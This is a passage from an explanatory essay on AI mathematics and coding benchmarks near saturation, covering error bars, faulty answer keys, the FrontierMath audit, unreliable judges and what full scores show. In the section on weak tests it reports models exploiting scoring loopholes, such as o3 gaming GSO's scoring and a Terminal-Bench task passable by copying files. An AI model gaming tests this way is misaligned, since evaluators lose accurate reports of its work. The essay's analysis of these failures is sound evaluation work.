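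Fitting the item model also takes a lot of data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a method that needs up to 90% fewer items, but notes that such methods typically rely on items whose difficulty is already known, which a new benchmark may not have. Some of this data exists for contest mathematics in a Stanford University database, which lists item-level results from *MathArena* covering 1,734 items and 104 test subjects. Wang is more sceptical, arguing that a model's answers vary too much for a handful of questions to give a reliable signal, however well chosen. Running each selected item several times would meet part of that objection but would reduce the savings.

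Wang also considers whether very hard problems, whose answers nobody can guess, need large samples. For a famous open problem, he accepts that one success is enough because nobody expected any. Once models have solved some of a benchmark's problems, though, comparing them needs ordinary statistics.

### When the last points matter

The last points can still matter to people who use the models, such as an engineer who leaves long jobs to one unsupervised. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each of which must be right, and errors on different steps are independent. A model that gets 98% of steps right finishes the job without error 67% of the time, and one that gets 99% right does so 82% of the time, so a one-point gap on each step becomes a 15-point gap on the whole job.

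To measure a model's failure rate in use, a tester would need many new problems, similar in kind and difficulty to those the model will meet, with answers that a program can check. The model must solve about 300 in a row before the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 for less than 0.1%. Contests can't supply new problems on that scale, but software can generate unlimited problems of some kinds. However, the figures above assume independent problems, and those from one template are not independent. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Varied templates would therefore matter more than the total number of problems.

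The tester should also run each problem several times. This distinguishes a model with a 98% chance of solving each problem from one that always solves 98% of the problems and never solves the rest. Hariri and colleagues include a measure called Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a problem succeed. With ten attempts, the first model scores 82% and the second 98%. The first model's errors are easier to correct, because its usual answer to each problem is right and a few repeats would reveal it. Repeating a problem doesn't help the second model, though its users could learn which problems not to give it.

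Reliability also includes recognising when a task is impossible, which contests hardly test. For the 87 items in BrokenArXiv, the MathArena team altered statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 38%, a gap of nearly five standard errors. On the 2026 USA olympiad, the two models' scores differed by about one mark out of 42.

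## Errors in answer keys, tests and grading

Error bars account for chance, but not for correct answers that are marked wrong. This can happen when an answer key is wrong, a test rejects a working program, or a grader misreads a proof. Such faults matter little while models fail most problems. If 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that solves 30% of the problems loses about one percentage point. A model that solves 99% appears to get about 4% wrong, but about three quarters of those apparent errors are correct answers marked against a wrong key.

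### How wrong keys lower the ceiling

A perfect solver would score about 97% on that benchmark, because the key is wrong on the other 3%. A model that scores 99% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key. Luck is unlikely to explain this when answers are hard to guess (a blind guess at an AIME answer is right one time in 1,000). The model may have made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, such as overlooking a case, but it may also have seen the key in training, so a score above a perfect solver's is a reason to suspect contamination.

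Let e be the share of wrong keys, p the model's success rate on problems with sound keys, and m the rate at which it gives the key's wrong answer on the rest. Its expected score is

(1 − e)p + em

Errors in an answer key can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose the key is wrong for 15 of a benchmark's 500 problems. Model A solves all 15 of these and 480 of the other 485. It has solved 495 problems but gets credit for only 480, a score of 96.0%. Model B solves only 475 of the 485, but it has memorised the key's wrong answers to eight of the 15. It gets credit for 483 problems, or 96.6%, and ranks first.

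If neither model ever matches a wrong key, m is zero for both. Both scores are then multiplied by 1 − e, so their order stays the same, but the gap between them shrinks and becomes harder to detect.

### The audit of FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark had far more errors than its makers had estimated. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem before its release. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20, similar to the rate in ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the estimate at release as 7%. By then Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and it assumed 10% to be cautious.

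In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. According to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the grading program had rejected correct answers to one problem from GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. The other problem had a faulty statement. Epoch AI corrected it and re-ran every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved the corrected version. Each of the 48 problems was worth about two points, so the faults had lowered those two models' scores by about four points. Many weaker models lost nothing, because a wrong key lowers the scores only of models that can solve the problem.

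In a May notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. Epoch AI released the corrected benchmark on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
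|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems after the audit | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Solving one of these problems takes a specialist hours or days, so a reviewer who reads through the solution can easily miss a slip. A model that can solve the problem gives reviewers an independent answer to compare with the key. That may be why the errors were found only after models became good at the benchmark.

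Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores were higher across the board on the corrected version and that the rankings were similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had set records of 50% and 38% on the old version three months earlier. These are different models, so the rise reflects both better models and better answer keys.

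Comparing one model's scores before and after the corrections would separate the two. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, says that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35.4% to 72.5%, mostly because of the corrections. The article draws on LM Council, a secondary leaderboard, and Epoch AI's announcement gives no such figures. The percentages correspond to 17 of the 48 private problems before the audit and 29 of about 40 after it, a gain of 12 correct answers. The audit also corrected 12 Tier 4 problems. For the corrections to explain the whole gain, GPT-5.5 would have to have failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, and it could not have solved any of the seven removed problems before the audit. This is possible but unlikely for a model that still failed more than a quarter of the problems, so luck or a change in the test conditions probably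 contributed.

The formula predicts these similar rankings when m is close to zero. FrontierMath's answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of guessing one at under 1%. If the faulty problems were of typical difficulty and impossible to get right, a ten-point difference in ability would have appeared as a six-point difference in scores on the old version. The faults could also have been spread unevenly between parts of the benchmark by chance, which might help explain why GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the held-out Tier 4 problems than on those OpenAI has.

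The audit also changes how to interpret models' earlier failures. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had solved 165 (57%) of the 290 private problems on Tiers 1–3 at least once. It then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, for a total of 132 tries per problem, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Assuming that 10% of problems were faulty and that models would solve some more, Epoch estimated that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for the models of the time.

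But the audit found that only about 57% of the problems on those tiers were sound, the same share that models had solved between them. The models may have solved nearly every sound problem. More likely, they also got credit for some faulty ones, perhaps by guessing what an ambiguous question meant. Either way, many of the unsolved problems must have been faulty, and a model can fail a faulty problem however many times it tries.

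The corrected keys seem much better. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies Epoch AI's data, lists a 100% score for GPT-6.1 Sol on the private problems in September 2026. The answers are so hard to guess that a model could hardly get full marks if several keys were still wrong.

### Omni-MATH and its judge

Even when the answer key is correct, a grader has to decide whether a model's answer matches it. Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, uses Omni-Judge, an inexpensive language model that the benchmark's makers trained for this task. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines both the problems and the judge.

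A mathematician read all the problems twice, and the team edited 647 of them (14.6%). Some of the edits only repaired formatting, so this is not an error rate. The team also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for automatic marking against a final answer, which is a more informative figure. Of these, 115 required a proof, although the key might contain only "Yes, proven". Another 61 came with a picture in the original contest that was usually missing from the benchmark, and 54 required an estimate.

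On 28 of the 61 picture problems, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information, and a manual check confirmed this. Omni-Judge marked 27 of these replies wrong. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 points out of 20 under the contest's own rule, but the judge gave it no credit. GPT-5 did get credit, however, for naming the smallest positive integer that appeared in no problem statement at a 2023 contest. It could not have worked this out without the contest papers, so it had probably seen them in training.

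The team then had five models solve the other 4,181 problems and graded every answer twice, once with Omni-Judge and once with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Kimi K2 Thinking scores 3.6 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro when Omni-Judge does the grading, and 3.1 points lower when GPT-5 mini does. By the usual formula, each gap is more than four standard errors, so a tester using only one judge would have declared a clear winner whichever judge it was, and adding more problems would only have made the tester more confident.

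To find out which judge to believe, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. In 14 of them the benchmark itself was at fault. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it couldn't tell whether two expressions were equal. Sometimes the test was easy and the expressions differed only in how far someone had simplified a fraction. Sometimes it was hard, as when the judge had to recognise that

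⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ = min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + … + min(1, 2n − 1)

where the brackets on the left mean rounding up. The mathematicians used several AI models to help them prove this.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of Omni-Judge's two kinds of error. If GPT-5 mini was always right, Omni-Judge rejected about 190 of GPT-5's 3,534 correct answers (5%) and accepted about 150 of its 650 or so wrong ones (23%). These errors nearly cancelled out, which is why GPT-5's total changed by only one point. If a judge rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones, a model that solves a share p of the problems scores

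p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

If grading rejects 5% of correct solutions (r) and accepts 23% of wrong ones (w), a perfect solver would score 95%. Improving from GPT-5's level to perfection, a true gain of about 15 points, would raise the score by only 11 points.

The problem gets worse if r is higher on hard problems, which are those a stronger model newly solves. For all five models, the two judges disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems. Suppose a model's true accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, but the judge accepts only half of the new correct answers and had already accepted 23% of the wrong answers they replaced. The score then rises by 10 × (0.50 − 0.23), or 2.7 points. On a chart, the model's ability would seem to plateau, although the judge caused most of the slowdown.

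GPT-5 mini was weaker than the models it judged, but it graded well because comparing two answers is usually easier than solving the problem. Its grading is still only as accurate as the answer key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals, but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 described all the solutions, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong, as its instructions required. The team did not check the whole answer key, so nobody knows how far below 100% a model that solved every problem would score on the cleaned benchmark.

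### Tests that pass wrong programs or reject right ones

In programming benchmarks, test cases do the work of the key. Weak tests let wrong programs pass, and narrow tests fail correct ones.

A weak test suite often has too few cases, or cases that are too ordinary. A program that fails on 2% of possible inputs has a 67% chance of passing 20 random tests (0.98²⁰ = 0.67), but only about a 1.8% chance of passing 200. A single input designed to expose the error would catch it every time. The contest site Codeforces therefore asks experienced testers to write deliberately flawed programs and look for inputs that make them fail. It also lets contestants submit inputs meant to break other people's accepted programs, and adds the successful ones to the official tests.

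Olympiad medallists built the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro largely from Codeforces problems. Gabor found in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that its public test cases were quite different from the original ones and let some incorrect programs through. The official leaderboard may use the original tests, but developers who run the benchmark themselves probably use the public ones. Weak tests raise every model's score, and they can saturate a benchmark early because models reach 100% before they can solve all the problems.

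Careful review doesn't catch every faulty test. Human reviewers spent an average of three hours on each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Gabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how well the tests covered each task, and it flagged 15 tasks as doubtful. Gabor then checked those 15, confirming problems in ten, rejecting two and leaving three undecided. In one of the ten, an AI was supposed to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. It could pass by copying the finished files from a folder it could read, because the tests checked only the files' contents.

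Models do take such shortcuts. Gabor cites the makers of GSO, a benchmark that tests how well models can make programs faster, who found that over half of the apparent solutions from OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of tests, so a model rewarded for exploiting a loophole in training can learn to look for others.

Tests that are too narrow can reject correct programs. Many contest tasks accept any valid answer, such as any one of several shortest routes, but a test that compares the output with a single stored answer will reject a program that gives a different valid one. If each of ten test cases had two valid outputs, a correct program that chose between them at random would match all ten stored answers one time in 1,024. Contest organisers avoid this by writing a small program that checks whether an output is valid.

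Narrow tests are harder to avoid in ordinary software work, because a bug report rarely specifies exactly how the repaired program must behave. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI dropped it in 2026 because many of its tests rejected working fixes and models had seen the solutions in training. Gabor notes that before then, models could for a time see later changes to the code they were repairing, and that Fulcrum, the company where Gabor was a research fellow, had found various other faults in the tasks.

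Gabor wants benchmarks to publish corrected versions often and keep the same tasks, so that testers only need to re-run models on the tasks that changed. Epoch AI did this for the faulty Tier 4 problem in January 2026. A benchmark maintainer, commenting on the essay, objected that a benchmark is meant to be a fixed set of tasks, and that companies often withdraw old models before anyone can re-run them. That is a real drawback, but old scores from a faulty test aren't comparable with anything either. Keeping both versions online under separate version numbers, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath, at least lets readers see which scores can be compared.

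### Three ways to grade a proof

A proof has no short answer to compare with a key. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) presents the 2025 IMO as a model for benchmarks with hard-to-grade answers, because judges applied the same criteria to AI solutions as to students'. One of that year's graders, however, disputed how official the process was. The IMO has had decades to refine its marking, and human graders can give partial credit and recognise an unexpected but valid approach.

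Grading is much slower for research-level proofs. First Proof, a test of AI systems on problems from working mathematicians, paid experts to assess the answers over two days of intensive review at Harvard. Scientific American reported that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, the standard journals use to accept a paper with minor revisions. Scientific American also reported that some answers were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. When a test has only a few problems, one borderline decision can change the ranking.

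Language models can grade thousands of proofs in the time a person takes to grade a few, but they can score incomplete proofs too highly. Nvidia's verifiers did this by about two points at the 2026 IMO. People therefore have to check the graders. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes a benchmark for this, in which a model must judge each step of an AI-written solution or find the first mistake. Human annotation for the benchmark took more than 500 hours, so automatic grading still depends on a lot of expert work.

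When a computer checks a proof in Lean, the weak point is the translation of the problem into Lean. For example, for every positive whole number n, there is a prime greater than n and no greater than 2n. If the person translating this theorem leaves out the word "positive", the statement also covers n = 0, for which no such prime exists. A system could then correctly disprove the Lean statement without showing anything wrong with the theorem.

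Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a benchmark of 68 problems that relies on Lean. A Google project had already translated 50 of them into Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18. These statements are fairly simple and have passed its initial review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. Checking 68 statements is still far less work than checking every proof that every model submits. Lean's main drawback for contests is that it accepts only complete proofs, so a solution with one gap, which might earn 5 or 6 points at the IMO, would earn none.

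## What a saturated score still tells

Scores near a benchmark's ceiling stop showing how fast models are improving, whatever sets that ceiling. They still give some information about a model's minimum capability and what that capability costs.

### How a ceiling bends a trend

Suppose a developer's models improve by one logit every quarter, which multiplies their odds of solving a typical problem by about 2.7 each time. The table shows this steady rise as percentages.

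| Quarter | Ability (logits) | Score | Gain (points) | Failures per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | | 881 |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 731 |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 500 |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 269 |
| 5 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 119 |
| 6 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 47 |
| 7 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 18 |
| 8 | 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 | 7 |

Ability rose as much in the eighth quarter as in the third, though the last four scores alone could give the impression that progress had almost stopped. The failures show the rise more clearly, because they fall by more than half at each of the last three steps.

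Converting scores back into logits undoes the distortion in theory, but on a short test it also magnifies the effect of luck. On 30 questions, going from 15 right answers to 16 adds 0.13 logits, while going from 28 to 29 adds 0.73. A perfect score can't be placed on the scale because its logit is infinite.

The best AI scores at the IMO were 28 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42, the maximum, in 2026. Continuing that trend would require 49 points in 2027, but the best score can now only stay level or fall, even if the systems improve.

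### Research results after the full score

Other evidence shows that AI's mathematical ability had not reached a limit in July 2026. By then, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move points according to polynomial formulas. It held that every such map with a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant has a polynomial inverse. The map (x, y) → (x + y², y) is a simple case. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map (u, v) → (u − v², v) undoes it. To check the counterexample, a mathematician need only work out the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that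 this check is very quick but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the counterexample.

A second result came from an ordinary chat. Philip Kerger, who teaches operations research at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked on and off for about a year on a problem in convex optimisation. The problem is to determine how well an algorithm that makes no random choices can minimise a bowl-shaped function on a high-dimensional ball, using only the function's values at points it chooses. Other researchers had also tried and failed to solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro wrote a first proof in 148 minutes and, in a follow-up chat, a refined version after 230 minutes. Kerger then published the proof with Lean code.

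About two weeks after the 2026 IMO, OpenAI published a larger set of ten solutions by an internal version of its next model, Astra, to problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the document has 249 pages and covers fields such as high-dimensional geometry and coding theory. The data published with the Lean proofs record a running time of one week. Willison (2026) reported a cost of less than $2,000 per problem, while noze, citing the trade press, gave about $2,000 for all ten. Willison was commenting directly on OpenAI's announcement, so the higher figure is more likely to be right.

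Willison also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. A later release gives some idea of how often such attempts fail. In October OpenAI published 722 AI-written research papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it succeeded on about 9%, even counting partial progress.

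These results show that two systems with 42 points at the IMO could differ enormously, since perhaps only one of them could settle a question that had been open for decades. The results don't measure how fast AI improved after July, because different models produced them, some unreleased, and nobody gave the same problems to the models of a year earlier.

### Did contest success predict research success?

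Many observers had warned against treating contest scores as evidence of research ability. After the first gold-medal results in July 2025, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt listed likely obstacles such as long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

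OpenAI drew a similar distinction the following February, when it published its attempts at First Proof, the test written by working mathematicians. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that research problems, unlike competition ones, require complete arguments in specialised fields, and that answers are hard to check without expert review.

Litt made his case most fully in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from January 2026. He thought the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as easy or medium IMO problems. A contest draws on a limited set of known techniques, and models had learned to apply those reliably. Research may also need a new definition, a new technique or a good conjecture, and he had seen no sign of these from AI. A mathematician who meets a new kind of object plays with examples for months until it becomes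 familiar. A model could read a paper about the object but, in his view, would need expensive retraining to learn to work with it.

He also expected AI's ability to stay uneven. Human mathematicians differ so much in approach that even the best can't prove everything their colleagues can. But there were only three or four good models, and they tended to solve the same problems. They were strong in optimisation and wherever writing code helps, but weak in algebraic geometry and number theory. He therefore suggested thinking of a model as one more mathematician, very good at some problems and bad at others.

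In a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, Litt had given a 25% chance that by early 2030 an AI could repeatedly and independently write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, for about $100,000 each. By the time of the interview, he thought 25% was a little low. He gave about a 15% chance that anyone would solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the famous Millennium Prize problems, within ten years, and predicted that AI would not independently solve any of those problems in that time.

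For a few months his description fitted the evidence well. In the second round of First Proof, which tested publicly available models on ten problems between March and June, the models were especially good at finding obscure references and persisting with familiar techniques. In one case, Scientific American reported, the AI completed an approach that the people who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. In May, Axiom Math told Axios that five leading journals had accepted proofs by its system (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026), but people had written the articles around them.

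In November 2026, ten months into Litt's ten-year timescale, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared. His prediction about the Millennium problems concerned AI working independently, so the proof doesn't necessarily contradict it, but his timescale was clearly much too long. The hypothesis also belongs to number theory, one of the fields in which he had found models weak.

The terms of the bet also look easier to meet than they did. At $2,000 per attempt and a 9% success rate, each success would cost about $22,000, well under the limit. But that calculation combines figures from two different projects, and few of the October results may be good enough for the *Annals*. Litt had also excluded one-off finds, such as a strange counterexample to a major conjecture, which fairly describes the Jacobian result.

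Litt's view that AI ability is uneven has held up better than his predicted dates. A 91% failure rate is compatible with superb work on the other 9%, and Kerger's problem came from optimisation, where Litt had said models were strong. But this unevenness hasn't prevented AI from solving very hard problems.

Contest success was therefore a better sign of later research results than its critics acknowledged, though it did not show which problems would be solved or when. It may not have led directly to those results, since the same training methods and growing computing budgets could have produced both.

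Mathematicians have begun to use AI more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some of the increase may reflect greater openness, but the 6% is hard to reconcile with Litt's guess in January that existing tools raised mathematicians' productivity by only a percent or two.

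### What a full score establishes

A full score shows the least a system can do. A system that scored 42 points on the 2026 IMO could solve six new olympiad problems to its grader's satisfaction, using the procedure and amount of computing it had. All of those conditions matter. Kimi K3 got 42 points in Deedy Das's unofficial test but only 35 in Cline's, even though Cline counted the model's best score on each problem from several attempts.

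A saturated score is very weak evidence of how well a model does other kinds of work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests AI agents on tax work, and an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of a marking scheme. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%, and Kimi K3 passed none. The threshold is strict, so a model that nearly always fails may still do much of each job correctly, but somebody would have to find and fix the rest.

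Models with the same IMO score can also differ in general reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both got full marks in unofficial tests on the 2026 IMO problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules, Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public environments that no model had beaten before. But GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead on the older ARC-AGI-2, by 92.5% to 90.4%.

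A full score also does not show how far ahead the next model will be. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on ARC-AGI-3 by November, a rise that no IMO score could have shown.

### Ranking cheaper models

Cline tested eight models on the 2026 IMO, including cheaper models and some leading ones. Each had no internet access and only a single instruction, to submit its strongest complete solution.

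| Model | Score | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | $0.23 |

The one-point gap between the top two models is meaningless, but the other six scores range from 35 down to 16. A more expensive model doesn't necessarily score higher. GLM 5.2 cost about 20 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash and scored nine points lower. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score is the most surprising in the table because the model uses only about 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token and had no special olympiad training, according to Cline.

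Cline called DeepSeek V4 Flash's 30 points a gold medal, one point above the cutoff. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. Nine of the 30 points were for partial solutions to three problems. AI judges had overrated Nvidia's incomplete proofs on the same paper by about two points, and an error of that size here would turn the gold into a silver.

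### Cost and time at full marks

Cost and running time can still separate systems that all have full marks. The $3.23 for GPT-5.6 Sol is strikingly low, but it covers only the best run, not the other attempts or the work of fixing software problems. Other unofficial full-mark runs reportedly cost about $20 to $51 and took between 2.5 and 17.4 hours. The longest took nearly twice the students' nine hours, so its 42 points aren't quite the same achievement as a student's.

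Cost is a useful second measure because it can keep falling after the score has stopped rising. But it doesn't purely reflect ability, since companies set their own prices and can change them at any time. Counting tokens avoids that problem. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists both tokens and time for each problem of the undergraduate exam. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens, and the second took 185 minutes and 6 million. Students have three hours for a session of six problems. Claude Opus 5 had a limit of 256,000 tokens for each IMO solution, so one full set of answers used at most about 1.5 million. AxiomProver had to write every step in Lean (the first proof runs to 652 lines), which probably explains much of the difference.

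A system can also finish sooner than another while using more tokens. For example, a system that makes a hundred attempts at once may take less time than one that makes ten in a row, but use ten times as much computing. A fair comparison needs both figures, including the time and tokens used in any failed runs.

### Catching faults

A saturated benchmark can still show that something has gone wrong with a new version of a model, even though it can't show that the new version is better. Suppose a model normally solves each AIME question 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it would get three or more of 30 questions wrong in only about one pass in 300. A developer who saw three wrong answers after an update would have good reason to investigate. For a model that normally solves 80%, three more wrong answers than usual would be unremarkable.

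A model may lose points because of faults in the software that runs it. When Cline first ran the IMO problems, the results exposed bugs in how its software let models use tools. Cline fixed the bugs and reran the models so that lost points would reflect their mathematics. Easy problems are good for finding such bugs because a strong model has few other reasons to fail them.

A change that makes a model worse only at very hard problems may not lower its AIME score, so developers also need harder tests.

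### When saturation means success

Saturation can mean that models have learned to do what a benchmark tests, rather than that the benchmark has failed. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark was valid, its saturation means the task "can be considered 'solved'". Someone building a tutor for school arithmetic should be glad that models get nearly everything right on a clean, well-checked set of such problems, and has little need for a harder set.

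The worth of a saturated score depends largely on whether people wanted the task itself done or used it as a stand-in for something else. The organisers of an olympiad already know the answers, so testers used the questions as a sign of general mathematical ability, and full marks settle little about that. Even when people want the task itself done, as with an AI tutor, 98% on a test may not be good enough if the remaining 2% are confident wrong answers given to children.

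### Which scores developers report

Saturation affects which results developers choose to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares Indian models with four leading models from the US and China. None of the four had a reported score on MATH-500 or the general-knowledge test MMLU, both widely regarded as saturated. The Indian company Sarvam AI reported 98.6% on MATH-500 and 90.6% on MMLU for its largest model.

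That 98.6% would fall within the range of the top five MATH-500 scores in the study of 60 benchmarks, 98.2% to 99.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test across many subjects, the same Sarvam model scored 11.2% with tools and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. A reader who saw only MATH-500 scores would think the two models were equally capable.

Missing scores are just as easy to misread. Agarwal and Jain point out that the developer may never have run the test, may have run it and kept the result private, or may have considered it irrelevant. Of the 12 organisations in India's national programme, only Sarvam AI published results across several areas, so readers can't tell from the public record whether the others have weak models or just don't publish scores.

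Dropping a saturated test saves space in a report and may be innocent, but it removes a way to compare new models with older ones. Anthropic tested earlier Claude models on the USA olympiad but reported an IMO result for Claude Opus 5. That result is impressive, but readers can't subtract an old USA olympiad score from it to see how much the models improved.

Developers can also choose whose measurements to use. For ArXivMath, a set of 49 questions drawn from research papers published in June 2026, Anthropic ran its own models and took its rivals' scores from the MathArena leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 86.7%, a gap of well under one standard error. Anthropic disclosed that the older Claude Opus 4.8 had scored higher in the company's own test than on the leaderboard, so part of Claude Opus 5's lead could come from the different set-ups. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 66.0%, was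 about three standard errors behind Claude Opus 5, too large a gap to attribute to chance.

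## Replacing the problems with newer, harder or unsolved ones

When a benchmark saturates, testers can keep the method and change the problems. Using new problems of the same kind gets rid of leaked answers, and using harder ones gives scores room to rise again. Some benchmarks introduced in 2026 consist entirely of problems that nobody had solved.

### New contests and new papers

MathArena started with final-answer contests, which the best models saturated within about a year. It is now what *Beyond Benchmarks* calls an evaluation platform. Its team tests new models soon after release, retires benchmarks that no longer distinguish between models and adds others. Of the original benchmarks, the team still maintains only the one based on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The table shows the benchmarks it has added.

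| Benchmarks | Items | What the model must do | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, HMMT 2026 | 63 | Give a final answer | Program |
| Apex, Apex Shortlist | 60 | Give a final answer to an unusually hard contest problem | Program |
| Kangaroo 2025 | 168 | Solve school problems that involve pictures | Program |
| USA olympiad 2026 and three university contests | 38 | Write a proof | Contest organisers, or the team's own experts |
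| ArXivMath | 103 | Answer a question drawn from a new paper | Program |
| BrokenArXiv | 87 | Refuse to prove a false statement | Language model |
| ArXivLean | 41 | Prove a recent result in Lean | Lean |

The proof contests have only 6 to 12 problems each, so the team uses them to follow the field as a whole rather than to rank models. It persuaded the organisers of two of the contests to do the grading. The Putnam's graders marked six sets of solutions, knowing that AI had written them. The jury of the Miklós Schweitzer, a Hungarian contest for undergraduates, marked one set without knowing that a language model had written it, which rules out any bias for or against machines.

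For the research benchmarks, a language model drafts questions from the latest preprints. It then checks that each question is well posed and self-contained, and that earlier work doesn't already give the answer. A team member reviews the questions that pass. Since the answers are in public papers, the models being tested can't use web search. This makes the test fairer but less like real research, because mathematicians look things up all the time.

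By May 2026 models averaged 84% across the platform, up from 45% a year earlier. Both figures are partly estimates, because the team doesn't run every model on every benchmark and predicts the missing scores from other models' results. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model, with 74% on research-level questions. Models still often produced supposed proofs of false statements, and they couldn't yet use Lean reliably on research problems.

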